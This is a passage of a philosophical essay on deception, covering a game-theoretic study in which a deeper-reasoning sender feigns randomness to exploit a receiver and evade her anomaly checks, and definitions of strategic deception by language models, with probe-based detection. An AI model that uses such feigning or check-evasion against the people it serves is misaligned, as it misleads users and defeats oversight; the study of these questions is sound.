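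Donald then estimates his chance of success by multiplying how far he thinks Ivan trusts him by how confident he is in his model of Ivan. If these are 0.8 and 0.9, the result is 0.72. A "reckless" deceiver needs only 0.25, so he attempts the deception, but a "cautious" one needs 0.75, so he tells the truth.

If Ivan doesn't trust Donald, he believes the opposite of what Donald says, so Donald could easily deceive him with a double bluff. But Donald's simulation assumes that Ivan will believe the answer. As described, Donald can recognise Ivan's distrust and give up, but he can't plan to use it as the Blue prisoner did.

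In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) study what happens when one player models another more deeply than the other models it. A player of depth −1 treats the other player as part of the environment. A player of depth 0 assumes the other has depth −1, a player of depth 1 assumes the other has depth 0, and so on. No player can represent anyone as deep as itself.

Their test is a game of twelve rounds. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver some share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way. If she rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

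The receiver has depth 0, and she knows of three kinds of sender. One kind makes random offers. The other two want to keep more than a certain share, either 0.1 or 0.5. They start with very low offers and raise them after a rejection, so she does best to reject their early offers. Rejecting a random sender's offer achieves nothing, so she accepts whatever she gets.

A sender of depth 1 can work this out, and it pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which the other two kinds would hardly ever make. Once the receiver decides that she is facing a random sender, the sender cuts its offers sharply. She keeps accepting them, because a random sender is as likely to produce one series of offers as any other. According to Alon and colleagues, a sender with the 0.1 threshold kept on average 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with the 0.5 threshold kept 70% more.

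This result depends partly on two of the model's assumptions. The receiver cannot conceive of a sender who models her, and the sender knows exactly how she reasons. In real life a deep reasoner may misjudge his target, like Dennett's clever poker players whose bluffs fail against stupid opponents. Still, the model shows that someone can be deceived because she reasons correctly from everything she is able to consider.

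Alon and colleagues also propose four conditions for deception. Deceiving must benefit the deceiver at least as much as anything else he could do. The target must think, for a time, that he is more likely to be of some false type than of his true one. She must do worse than she would have if she had detected the deception. He must also model others more deeply than she does.

These describe the sender's scheme well, but they are too strict for deception in general. On the traditional definition, Nicole deceived Isaac when she let him think she had come because she needed a shelf, even though he was probably better off for it. Kant's householder could deceive the thief even if he is the worse reasoner, provided the thief isn't thinking carefully at the time.

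### A defence for the shallower player

The receiver can't work out what the sender is doing when he reasons more deeply than she does, but she can notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues compare her to ants guarding a nest. A parasite that looks like an ant may get past them, but they could still notice that it eats and never works.

They therefore give her two checks. The first tests whether the offers so far resemble those of some kind of sender she knows about. For example, it compresses the series of offers with an ordinary file-compression program and compares the result with 200 simulated series. If the offers repeat too much, they compress more than the simulated ones do. The second tests whether her total winnings are within the range she should expect from that kind of sender.

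If no kind of sender passes both checks, she rejects every offer for the rest of the game. This costs her money too, but a deeper sender can predict this and so has a reason to avoid provoking her.

In the simulations, the deeper senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and let the receiver win roughly what a random sender would have given her. The gap between the players' incomes narrowed. Alon and colleagues then tried 25 combinations of settings for the two checks, with 50 runs of each. The sender with the 0.5 threshold took part only when the checks were lenient, because a convincing imitation would have cost it too much under stricter ones. The sender with the 0.1 threshold kept up its imitation until the next convincing offer would have lost it money. It then set off the defence, after which neither player earned anything.

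The defence did not always help the receiver. Some settings left her reward about the same as without the checks, but others cut it by more than half. Strict checks also made her reject offers from senders that really were random. A smaller gap between the players' rewards may therefore just mean that both received less.

The checks detect surprising behaviour, not an intention to deceive. The receiver treats a mismatch as a sign of an opponent who reasons more deeply because the model allows no other explanation. Outside the model, someone who doesn't behave as we expect may be unusual, confused or used to different manners. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive check of this kind might help explain suspicious or conspiratorial thinking.

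### Systems whose beliefs and intentions are in doubt

The sender in this game contains something like a belief about the receiver because its designers put one there. It is much less clear whether a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, believes or intends anything. Some philosophers therefore define deception by such systems without mentioning the system's beliefs.

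Christian Tarsney defines a statement as deceptive about some question if it tends to move the hearer further from what she would believe after seeing all the relevant information and having enough time to think. Leonard Dung defines a system as having a minimal capacity to deceive if it can cause false beliefs, or prevent true ones, and does so because this serves its goals. By "goals" Dung means whatever goals are useful for explaining and predicting what the system does.

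In a 2026 draft, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann objects that such definitions can't separate deception from error. In one example, Mary tells John that it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. He laughs at her, so she shows him the phone, because convincing him would stop the laughter. He comes to believe that it is Tuesday. Mary has moved him away from the truth, but she believed the date herself, so she was only mistaken.

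Thormann describes a similar case involving a language model. Many people on internet forums claim that there is a seahorse emoji. Suppose they are wrong, and a model trained on their posts represents the claim as true. When a user asks, the model answers that the emoji exists and links to one of the posts. This answer is deceptive on Tarsney's definition, and can also meet Dung's if pleasing users is one of the model's goals, even though the model in some sense takes the answer to be true.

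Thormann acknowledges that neither Tarsney nor Dung offered a definition of planned deception. Dung also agrees that if a system has beliefs, they matter more than its goals to whether it deceives. So the dispute is partly about what to say about systems that have something less than beliefs.

Thormann defines states that function in some ways like beliefs and desires. A system has a "g-belief" that p and a "g-desire" that q if it has two states that together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true. It must also be possible to change the behaviour by changing either state alone. A thermostat meets this definition because one state tracks the temperature, the other sets the target, and changing either can turn the heating on or off. A table doesn't, because it always does the same thing. Since a thermostat can have g-beliefs, saying that a system has them doesn't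 imply that it is conscious or has a mind.

On Thormann's definition, a strategically deceives b about p if the following conditions hold:

1. a's behaviour causes b to believe p, which is false, or stops her from coming to believe ¬p.
2. a g-believes ¬p.
3. a's behaviour results from a g-desire that b believe p, or that she not believe ¬p, together with a g-belief that the behaviour will make her believe p.

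Mary and the emoji model fail the second condition. A thermostat fails the third because it can't represent what anyone believes. An opossum that plays dead as a reflex also fails the third. Like Krstić's account of deceptive behaviour, Thormann's relies on functions, but Thormann assigns the function to the states that guide the behaviour. A completely new ruse can therefore be deceptive if established states produce it.

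Like several of the modal definitions, this one has no evidence condition. Ben's surgeon counts as deceiving him because the surgeon g-believes that there are no vampires, wants Ben to believe in them, and expects the operation to make him believe in them. A machine that altered someone's brain would also count as deceiving that person. The definition covers stopping someone from learning the truth too, so it includes some of what Mahon calls keeping people in the dark.

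Tarsney looks only at behaviour because a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Thormann agrees, but argues that a system with the right internal states can adapt what it says to each person and is therefore more likely to succeed. Both can be right. Tarsney's test suits someone who wants to protect the user from false information about emojis, but anyone who wants to know whether the model will go on misleading her once it has the correct information needs to know what it was trying to do. But people would ordinarily call the emoji answer "misleading", and it seems better to keep "deceptive" for something closer to what people do when they deceive.

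Researchers don't yet know whether language models have the states that Thormann describes. They have trained simple programs, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity whether it is processing a true or a false statement, or what a character in a story believes. In one experiment, a model that had been told to lie answered honestly after part of its internal activity was replaced. Thormann thinks this evidence doesn't yet show that a model represents how its own answers will affect someone else's beliefs, or that such representations guide what it says. He suggests looking for these representations while a model gives a deceptive answer, then interfering with them to see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving.

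Evidence of this kind would also help show what the defender who always defends believes about its own strength. It defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour in that one game can't show this. If it has a state that tracks its strength and would affect its behaviour in other situations, then a strong defender can believe that it is strong, and a weak one can know that it is bluffing.
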